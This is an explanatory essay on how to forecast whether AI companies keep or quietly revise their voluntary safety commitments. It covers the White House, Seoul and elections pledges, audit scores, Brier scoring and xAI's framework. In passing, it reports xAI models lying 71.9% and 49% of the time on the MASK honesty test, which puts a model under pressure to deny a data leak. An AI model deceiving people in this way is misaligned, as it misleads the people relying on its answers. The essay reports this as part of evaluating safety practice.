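# Forecasting whether voluntary AI safety commitments will be kept or quietly revised

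## What counts as a commitment, and what counts as keeping it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and misuse, and slow down or stop if the risks grow too large. Most of these are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required the company to make. Brittney Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, that governments let the companies lead partly because the companies understood their own systems best and regulation could not keep pace.

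Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near set danger levels. Any such count depends on which statements count as promises and what counts as keeping them.

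### Four kinds of promise

In a joint pledge, several companies sign one text in front of a government. Companies did this at the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. Rivals with different interests all have to accept the wording, so it tends to be general, and each signatory works out for itself what it requires.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can amend the text.

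Other pledges commit money, staff or computing power. OpenAI, for instance, promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Even when a pledge includes a number, outsiders usually can't check it because only the company sees the accounts. These pledges also cost the company money from the start.

Limits on use are promises not to let customers do certain things with a model. Axios notes that some AI companies once broadly prohibited military work and now seek it. A company gives up little by keeping such a limit until a customer offers a contract that the limit rules out.

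### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks rest on the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). X is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the safeguards are required.

An invented company, Northlight, worries that a future model could help an amateur break into a power grid's control systems. It defines its threshold as the point where people with no security training, helped by the model, can usually take over a realistic replica of a grid network within a week. Running that trial on every model would be slow, so Northlight also writes a quick evaluation of 40 hacking exercises. Each is easier than the real attack, so a model that fails most of them would be very unlikely to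 manage the attack itself. Northlight sets the alarm at a low score, 15 out of 40, because better prompting or extra tools might bring out abilities that the test missed.

Northlight's next model solves 9 exercises, and the company releases it as usual. The one after that solves 22. Northlight runs the full trial, and the amateurs succeed, so its framework now requires two safeguards. The model's filters must withstand hired attackers for 200 hours, and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) must be kept in storage that criminal groups cannot break into. The storage is ready, but the attackers get past the filters in 30 hours. If Northlight follows its framework, it delays the release until the filters pass. If the storage had failed too, the framework would have required Northlight to stop training stronger models.

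Northlight used its own judgement at every step. It chose the exercises and the alarm level, hired the attackers and decided what counted as a pass. Companies most often leave out the last step, stopping. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. A company may also add a competitor clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without them. Karnofsky's Carnegie primer recommended escape clauses of this general sort for early voluntary promises, since otherwise careful companies might lose the race to careless ones.

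### Promises that their authors can edit

Northlight could also rewrite its framework in the week the filters failed. Whether a policy is a commitment at all if its author can change it at will was actively disputed after Anthropic dropped its promise, in February 2026, to pause if it could not meet its own safety standards. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he granted that readers could easily take it as the company "binding ourselves to the mast". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on the promise, that Anthropic's own staff had defended it as firm, and that the company had broken it even if changing course was right.

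The practical approach for forecasting is to treat the text in force on a given date as the commitment, and to count a later weakening as one of the ways it can end. Otherwise, a developer whose commitment allows amendments could weaken it and still be counted as having kept it.

A framework may contain statements of quite different strength, so a forecaster has to check which kind is at issue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. It also describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". Anthropic has said that falling short of those goals would "reflect poorly" on it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Still, missing such a goal is weaker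 evidence of bad faith than breaking a rule.

### How a promise can end

Eight outcomes cover the cases. The right-hand column gives the answer to the question "did the company keep this promise by its date?"

| Outcome | What happened | Kept by its date? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what the text required, on time | Yes |
| Kept late | The company did it after the date | No |
| Unmet | The date or trigger came and the company did not act | No |
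| Reinterpreted | The text stayed the same, but the company read it so that it did not apply to the case at hand | Usually no; an arbiter may have to rule |
| Openly revised | The company weakened the text, announced the change and explained it | No |
| Quietly revised | The company weakened the text without announcing it, or without saying that it was a weakening | No |
| Replaced by law | A statute now requires the conduct | Yes, if the law asks at least as much and the company complies |
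| Not yet tested | Nothing has yet triggered the duty | No answer |

It can be hard to tell whether a company has ignored a commitment or reinterpreted it. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty, and a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher classifies this as ignoring the rules. But xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, which makes this a reinterpretation, even if the argument is weak.

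A company can revise its framework quietly even while publicizing the new version. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular purpose). He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Fortune (2025) reported. Whether a revision counts as quiet depends on whether the company pointed out the weakening, and readers can disagree about how plainly it did so.

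Laws often replace voluntary commitments only in part. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but lets them decide most of its content. Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to meet this requirement, according to Gallagher, so its more detailed promises stayed voluntary.

A commitment that has not yet been tested is easy to mistake for one that has been kept. Until a model reaches the threshold, a promise to stop there requires a company only to run evaluations. Karnofsky's primer presented this as a selling point, because people who thought dangerous abilities were far off could accept an if-then commitment that they expected to involve little more than testing. Years without a breach may therefore show only that no model has come near the threshold. A company can also withdraw the promise before it is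 tested. Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pause promise while stating that the situation it feared, one company pausing as others pressed on, had "not yet arisen".

### From a loose promise to a question with an answer

A forecast needs a question that someone can settle later without an argument. Metaculus, a large forecasting site, asks writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms, fix a date, name an authoritative source, consider edge cases and provide a fallback in case the source disappears. It also recommends checking that a genuine clairvoyant, given the question, could say definitely whether the event happened, a test it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting.

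An early forecasting question about an AI pledge shows what can go wrong. On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, Oliver Habryka, a critic of Anthropic's policy, asked whether the policy's security commitments, as they stood on October 28, 2023, would lead the company to stop building more powerful models for at least a month. Habryka and an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, would settle the answer together, and could call on a list of five other people if they disagreed. Traders soon asked whether future commitments counted too, and what would happen if Anthropic replaced the original ones. Habryka ruled that replacements that were roughly stronger could still produce a yes, but a mixed set of changes would mean no, since the original commitments would then not have mattered much. Traders at one point gave such a pause an 11% chance. In April 2026 Mowshowitz put the chance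 at about zero.

The same steps work on a real sentence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 14, 2025, describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". A clairvoyant could not settle whether the company kept this commitment, because the sentence has no end date and leaves open who decides what a model is capable of and which level of risk is acceptable.

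"Capable of causing catastrophic harm" can become "at a capability threshold, according to Anthropic's own report on the model", because outsiders cannot run the full tests. "Acceptable levels" can become the safeguards that version 2.2 lists for that threshold. The policy also let Anthropic's leadership approve interim measures offering the same assurance, so the question must state whether those count. The word "train" has to go, since outsiders rarely know what a company is training. The result might read:

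> From May 14, 2025 to the end of May 14, 2026 (UTC), will Anthropic keep its rule against releasing a model at a capability threshold without the safeguards that version 2.2 of its policy lists for it? The question resolves yes if Anthropic releases at least one such model, its reports show the safeguards (or published interim measures) in place on every release day, and it does not weaken the rule during the period. It resolves no if Anthropic releases such a model without those safeguards or measures, or weakens the rule. It is void if Anthropic releases no such model and leaves the rule unchanged. The answer is based on Anthropic's model reports and policy changelog. If Anthropic stops publishing either, an arbiter named in advance decides from press reports.

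This question resolves no because on February 24, 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its competitors did. It would resolve no even if every model released that year had carried every safeguard. A forecaster who cares mainly about conduct would need a second question without the revision rule, and that question might resolve differently.

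### Scoring a forecast, and where to start one

Probability forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives the question above a probability of 0.8.

- If the answer is yes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If the answer is no, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

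A kept promise therefore scores 0.04. A promise scores 0.64 if the company kept it late, didn't keep it, or revised it, whether openly or quietly. A promise that was reinterpreted, or that a law replaced, scores either 0.04 or 0.64, depending on the ruling. An untested promise gets no score. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every promise that is scored.

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of a yes is 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 scores on average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecast of 1 scores on average 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. A single result is still weak evidence of anyone's skill, because an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

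The natural starting point for a forecast is the base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended a given way. Knowledge of the particular case is useful when it improves on the base rate. Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) illustrates this with ten rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best by answering 0.3 every time. That would have given an error score of 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier added up the errors for both rain and no rain, so his scores are double those of the modern version.)

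Counting untested AI safety promises as kept can inflate the base rate. Suppose companies kept six of twenty past promises, broke four and never faced a test on the other ten. Counting the untested promises as kept gives a base rate of 16 in 20, or 0.8, while leaving them out gives 6 in 10, or 0.6. If companies continue to keep six in ten of the promises that are tested, a forecaster who says 0.8 each time will average a Brier score of 0.28, where lower is better. That is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, while a forecaster who says 0.6 will average 0.24. The choice of similar cases also matters, because a record of companies publishing documents on time is poor evidence about whether they would halt a profitable release.

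### The letter and the spirit

A company can meet the exact terms of a commitment and still defeat its purpose. After the episode with its coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time on the same honesty test, one point under the 50% limit. Gallagher treats this as part of the same failure, and it is hard to believe that a model that lies 49% of the time is safe if one that lies 51% of the time is not. The release would still count as compliant in a forecasting question about the 50% limit.

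Juan Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021), calls a question misaligned when its wording doesn't match what the person asking wants to know. His example is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the market resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. More precise wording does not fix this and may make it worse. A trusted arbiter with room for judgement can rule on what a question was meant to ask, but forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's ruling as well as the event.

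It is usually better to forecast separately whether an AI pledge's text will be followed, which documents can settle, and whether its purpose will be met, which a named arbiter decides. On Habryka's market, one trader thought it fairly likely that Anthropic would pause for a month or two, make a token effort and carry on, but gave about 5% to a pause long enough to solve the underlying problem.

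## The 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 elections accord

On July 21, 2023, seven companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These were the first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them, in substance, as follows:

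1. Test new models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts play the attacker. The tests should cover weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
2. Share information about dangers with governments and other companies.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognize them.
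6. Publish reports on what major new models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests.
7. Prioritize research on risks to society, and protect privacy and children.
8. Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help the public understand it.

Several of these commitments require effort rather than a result. The companies would "work toward" sharing information and "invest in" security, so a company that spent slightly more on security than before has arguably kept that promise. The text set no deadline, and the companies only "intend" it to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues. The Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the text also did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

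The scope was also narrow. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. This exempted every model already on the market and any new model that did not surpass them, so a company that trailed the leaders could keep releasing models without having to red-team or report on them.

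Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). For this round the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so companies well behind GPT-4 also had duties. Apple signed in July 2024.

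### How the audit worked

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored press reports and leaks, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1.

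Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so careful readers could interpret the wording differently.

For example, companies committed to internal red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". To earn the point for this indicator, a company had to distinguish its internal testing from its external testing and show that the internal testing covered at least those three areas.

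Seven companies passed. Microsoft passed by describing a dedicated team that probes its latest models for safety and security flaws. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises but scored zero because it had not shown which risks they covered. Apple and IBM failed for much the same reason, and Stability AI failed because it did not separate internal from external testing. Six of the nine companies that scored zero had described some red-teaming or similar testing of their models. The researchers found no evidence that the other three had red-teamed their own models.

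### The scores

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, an average of 53% (the abstract on the journal's website gives 52%). OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The table groups Wang and colleagues' published point-by-point scores by commitment and by signing round. Only the column for all sixteen companies includes Apple.

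| Commitment | Indicators | All 16 companies | July 2023 signers | September 2023 signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 57% | 21% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 43% | 33% |
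| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 23% | 38% | 13% |
| **All indicators** | **30** | **53%** | **69%** | **45%** |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for securing model weights, 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis software company, which the abstract counts as a zero. The detailed scores give it full marks on weights because it does not seem to build frontier models. Excluding Palantir gives 18%. Securing model weights has the lowest score of the eight commitments under all three calculations, and Anthropic was the only company to disclose a programme against insider threats.

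The July signers scored much higher than the September signers, and two extra months can hardly explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. Membership earned two of the thirty points, but dropping those two indicators only narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 30.

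### What a point is worth

As the red-teaming example shows, a zero may mean that a company disclosed too little. Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish, so a company could keep most of the others without publishing anything. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they protect model weights, since the details might help a thief. Still, at least one company earned each of the three points for securing weights, so some disclosure was clearly possible.

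Companies received other zeros for things they had probably not done. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for red-teaming all the listed risks, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Microsoft or Meta tested for self-replication. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* had reported the same gap a year after the first signing. Meta told Transformer that it tested whether its models could hack autonomously, which might be a precursor to self-replication, but the commitment explicitly lists self-replication itself.

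Some points were also easy to earn. All sixteen companies got one for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. Other points were automatic because the commitment did not apply. Eight companies, for example, got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because their flagship products generated neither. Removing all the automatic points, including Palantir's for weights, lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%.

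Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, are the clearest example of a commitment that a company could meet with a token effort. The fourth commitment gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of what to reward, but according to Transformer, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, told Transformer that the wording was so loose that a company could arguably keep the promise with a bounty that excluded many of its models' problems. In the audit, Microsoft earned both points for bounties, while Google and Meta earned one each.

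OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Transformer reported in 2024 that the company's bounty programme excluded problems with its models. But Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, and they describe the programme in their notes as expanded to cover model issues, citing a 2023 OpenAI document. Anyone resolving a forecasting question on this promise would have to read the programme's own rules.

The audit was also stricter than the commitment's text, which lets a company either set up a new bounty or add AI to an existing one. The audit awards a separate point for each. Counting either as enough would raise the score for this commitment from 34% to 50%.

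For these reasons, 53% is a poor base rate for whether AI companies keep their promises. It is closer to the share of small, fairly specific steps for which a company had published some evidence within about a year and a half. We also can't tell from it how many of those steps the companies would have taken anyway. For example, all sixteen reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell them.

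The scores are more useful for comparing companies and commitments. Without the four indicators on marking content, which so many companies passed automatically, the average is 47%. Forecasting 0.47 for every remaining pair would give a Brier score of 0.249. Using each commitment's average instead would lower that to 0.229, and using each company's average would lower it to 0.210. Both improvements are somewhat overstated, because the averages come from the same scores they are used to predict. Still, which company made a commitment seems to have mattered more than which of the eight commitments it was.

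### After the snapshot

An audit at a single date can't show a reversal. A company that tested thoroughly in 2023 and stopped in 2025 would look the same at the end of 2024 as one that kept testing.

Political backing for the commitments changed soon after the cut-off. President Biden had followed them with an executive order on AI in October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Before Trump took office, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the companies would face less federal pressure and that safety would become less of a priority. The commitments were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues note that its repeal did not undo them.

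In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, replied that it still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Removing a promise from a website doesn't revise it if the company still stands by it, but does make it easier to forget. The lapse was odd for Anthropic, which Wang and colleagues praised for keeping a public page that matches its practices to its promises. For instance, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* links the certification of its AI management system to the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct.

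The researchers released their sources and search scripts, so others could repeat the audit, but no one seems to have published a full rescoring since. A second audit would be useful even with the same imperfect indicators, because a drop from one point to zero on any of them could indicate a reversal.

### The elections accord

Technology companies signed another joint pledge, the AI Elections Accord, at the Munich Security Conference on February 16, 2024. They promised "reasonable precautions" to stop people using AI tools to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The accord covered only that year's elections, so unlike the White House commitments, it had a natural end date.

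The accord's signatories made eight commitments. They promised to develop tools to trace AI-generated content, assess their models for election risks, and detect and respond to deceptive content on their platforms. They also promised to work with one another and with civil society, tell the public what they were doing, and educate voters. The Brennan Center, a nonprofit law and policy institute, welcomed the accord but criticized it early on for vague wording and for not requiring progress reports. It added that half the signatories had made similar promises to the Biden administration the summer before, and asked who could judge what they had done to keep them.

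The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed whether the accord's 27 signatories had kept their commitments. It accepted, without verifying, what the companies had reported in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, on the accord's website that September, and in reply to the center's own request in December. It rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported, and exempted companies from commitments that did not fit their products.

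Even on those generous terms, many companies reported little. About 85% gave some information to Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half posted an update on the accord's website, and only twelve answered the institute, which had asked them to go through the commitments by number, according to emails published by the Brennan Center (2025). Companies may be more willing to report to someone with power over them, though by December some may have felt they had already answered.

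The reports that did arrive were patchy, covering on average about two-thirds of the eight commitments. The social network X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" but did not explain what the teams did. On the accord's website, the *Progress Update* includes an entry from LG AI Research that lists an office assistant for LG's employees as progress because the assistant cites its sources, but it is unclear how the tool protected elections.

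Google's answers on educating voters show how much the ratings depended on what a company wrote down. In its website update, Google mentioned support for media literacy in general terms, and the institute rated the commitment partly met. In its reply to Warner, Google listed election information panels and a €25 million investment in media literacy, and the institute rated the commitment met. The institute fairly used the better rating in its overall table, but a company that had done as much and written only the vaguer version would have received a lower rating.

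Failure to report had an even larger effect. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), an appendix on methods, shows that 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report on the occasion being rated. The other 34.5% came from reports that skipped a commitment. For example, Anthropic's reply to Warner covered seven of the eight commitments and left out public education.

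These ratings are therefore weak evidence of what companies did to protect elections, but better evidence of how transparent they were, because the signatories had promised to keep the public informed. The institute recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by experts from universities and civil society.

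## The 2024 Seoul commitments, with Google and xAI as test cases

The White House commitments had no deadline and did not require companies to publish a plan for dangerous models. The next joint pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, included both. The British and South Korean governments announced on May 21, 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, that sixteen companies had agreed to it. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu, now called Z.ai (China).

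Four more companies signed later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that it added companies to the list on February 7, 2025, three days before the main deadline.

### What the text required

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI laws and policies. Its eight numbered paragraphs commit the companies, in substance, to do the following:

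1. Assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how they chose them, and check whether a model has crossed them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks within those thresholds.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
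5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this.
6. Assign people and resources to carry it out.
7. Tell the public how they are implementing the commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away too much sensitive commercial information.
8. Explain how governments, academics and other outsiders are involved in checking the risks and the company's adherence to its framework.

The companies also reaffirmed a list of good practices that closely follows the White House commitments, from red-teaming to marking AI-generated content.

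A forecaster can check whether a company kept its promise to publish by looking at its website on the due date. The promise to stop is much harder to check. According to a note to the text, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the text includes no provision for who would make that assessment.

The text also allows companies' approaches to the eight paragraphs to "evolve", as long as they publicly explain the changes and the reasons. A quiet revision therefore breaks the Seoul commitments. Since the promise not to develop or deploy is in the fourth paragraph, a company could argue that it may drop that promise if it explains why. Anthropic publicly explained its decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral pause, so it has a better case under this clause than a company that weakened its framework without comment.

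### Who published

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of frameworks, gives the position in December 2025:

| Position in December 2025 | First sixteen signatories | Later four |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing published | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

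Nine of the first sixteen signatories had published a framework by the end of February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. xAI had published only a draft and finished it in August, so it kept its promise late at best. The other six missed the deadline and still had not met the commitment ten months later. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

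Twelve of the twenty signatories, or 60%, had therefore published something that METR counted as a framework. Nine of the eleven American companies had done so, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. A forecast of 0.6 for every company would have had a Brier score of 0.24, while separate forecasts for American and other companies, each set at the group's own average, would have scored 0.18. As with the White House scores, this comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the second method, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

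The number of companies with a published framework seems to have stayed at twelve in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, found that Z.ai and Mistral still had not published one. The index doesn't cover the other six companies without a framework, and no public tracker seems to have added a thirteenth since.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR's list a month later did not include one, and the institute's 2026 index matches METR's list, so the November entry was probably a mistake.

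Some of the missing companies may matter little, because the commitments define frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Z.ai is harder to dismiss, because CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that the company's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out in June 2026.

Mistral has continued to sign pledges, though its willingness to sign has so far been a poor guide to whether it will publish. It joined the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in November 2026 it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained the call was too weak.

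### The Chinese signatories

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit itself (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Three Chinese companies eventually signed, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none had fulfilled the commitments by mid-2025. METR's list had no framework from any of them in December 2025.

Chinese companies made similar promises at home. Seventeen, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. Five others signed an updated version in July 2025 (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The companies pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, using red-teaming among other methods. The Carnegie Endowment found the language strikingly close to that of the Seoul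 commitments.

The Chinese industry lacked a published if-then framework. In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote a model framework for companies to adopt, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that Chinese regulators make such policies compulsory.

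A company without a published safety framework may still test its models. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. But companies that signed in Seoul promised to disclose their safety work, so undisclosed tests would not fulfill that promise.

### What was in the frameworks

A company could meet the deadline with a framework that left out what the commitments said it should contain. METR recorded which of nine common elements appear in each of the twelve frameworks. Three of those elements correspond to the core of the Seoul text: capability thresholds, conditions for halting release, and conditions for halting development. Combining METR's lists gives the following:

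| Stage | Companies | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the commitments | 20 | 100% |
| Published a framework | 12 | 60% |
| Framework includes capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| It also has conditions for halting both release and development | 6 | 30% |

The six are Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia published frameworks without capability thresholds. Amazon and xAI had thresholds and conditions for halting a release, but no conditions for halting development. Magic had conditions for halting development but none for halting a release. But all twelve frameworks explain how the company will update them.

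METR checked only whether an element was present, which is a low bar. The Midas Project also tried to judge quality in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the first sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Six companies received an F, and these were probably the six original signatories that had no framework.

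The grades reflect one watchdog's opinion of how well each company wrote and implemented its policy, so Anthropic's B- does not mean it broke its promise. More usefully, the tracker found that even the better frameworks had vague thresholds that left out important risks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a later and more detailed assessment, reached a similar conclusion after scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The companies never agreed to those criteria, so a low score doesn't mean a company broke a promise. For forecasting, the relevant finding is that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to predict what a company will do or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word.

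Having a safety framework can look little better than having none. In the 2026 index, the outside reviewers gave xAI a D for its framework and gave Z.ai, which had none, a D-. On the day of the Seoul announcement, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, an otherwise fairly hopeful post, warned that if a company wrote a basically meaningless framework, "people might not notice". People did notice, the Midas Project within days, but their criticism had no formal consequences because the commitments didn't include any.

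### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI published its draft on the first day of the Paris summit. In the draft, xAI (2025) applied the rules only to "future models not currently in development", so they covered neither the models it was selling nor the ones it was building. Gallagher describes the document as mostly placeholders. It also didn't explain how xAI would identify and put in place safeguards, as Dataconomy reported, although the third Seoul paragraph asks for exactly that.

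xAI promised an updated version of its framework within three months, by May 10, 2025. It published the finished framework on August 20, more than three months after that date and six months after the Seoul deadline.

Most companies describe their thresholds in words, but xAI's new framework set numerical limits on public tests. One limit used MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, then ask about the same matter neutrally and compare the answers. For example, they might tell a model to act as a company's press officer, give it a memo about a data leak and have a reporter ask whether there was one. If the model denies the leak to the reporter but confirms it when asked neutrally, the denial counts as a lie.

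xAI's condition for releasing a system was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". This is the limit that Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model, exceeded at 71.9% about a week later, and that xAI said did not apply to a model designed for coding.

xAI's argument has some merit. A coding assistant is rarely asked to act as a press officer, so a test built on such scenarios may reveal little about how it behaves when coding. But the framework did not exempt coding models because, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out, xAI stated the rule without any condition about a model's abilities or use. Gallagher adds that loss of control, the danger the honesty limit was supposed to address, is arguably greater for coding models because they act on their own inside computer systems.

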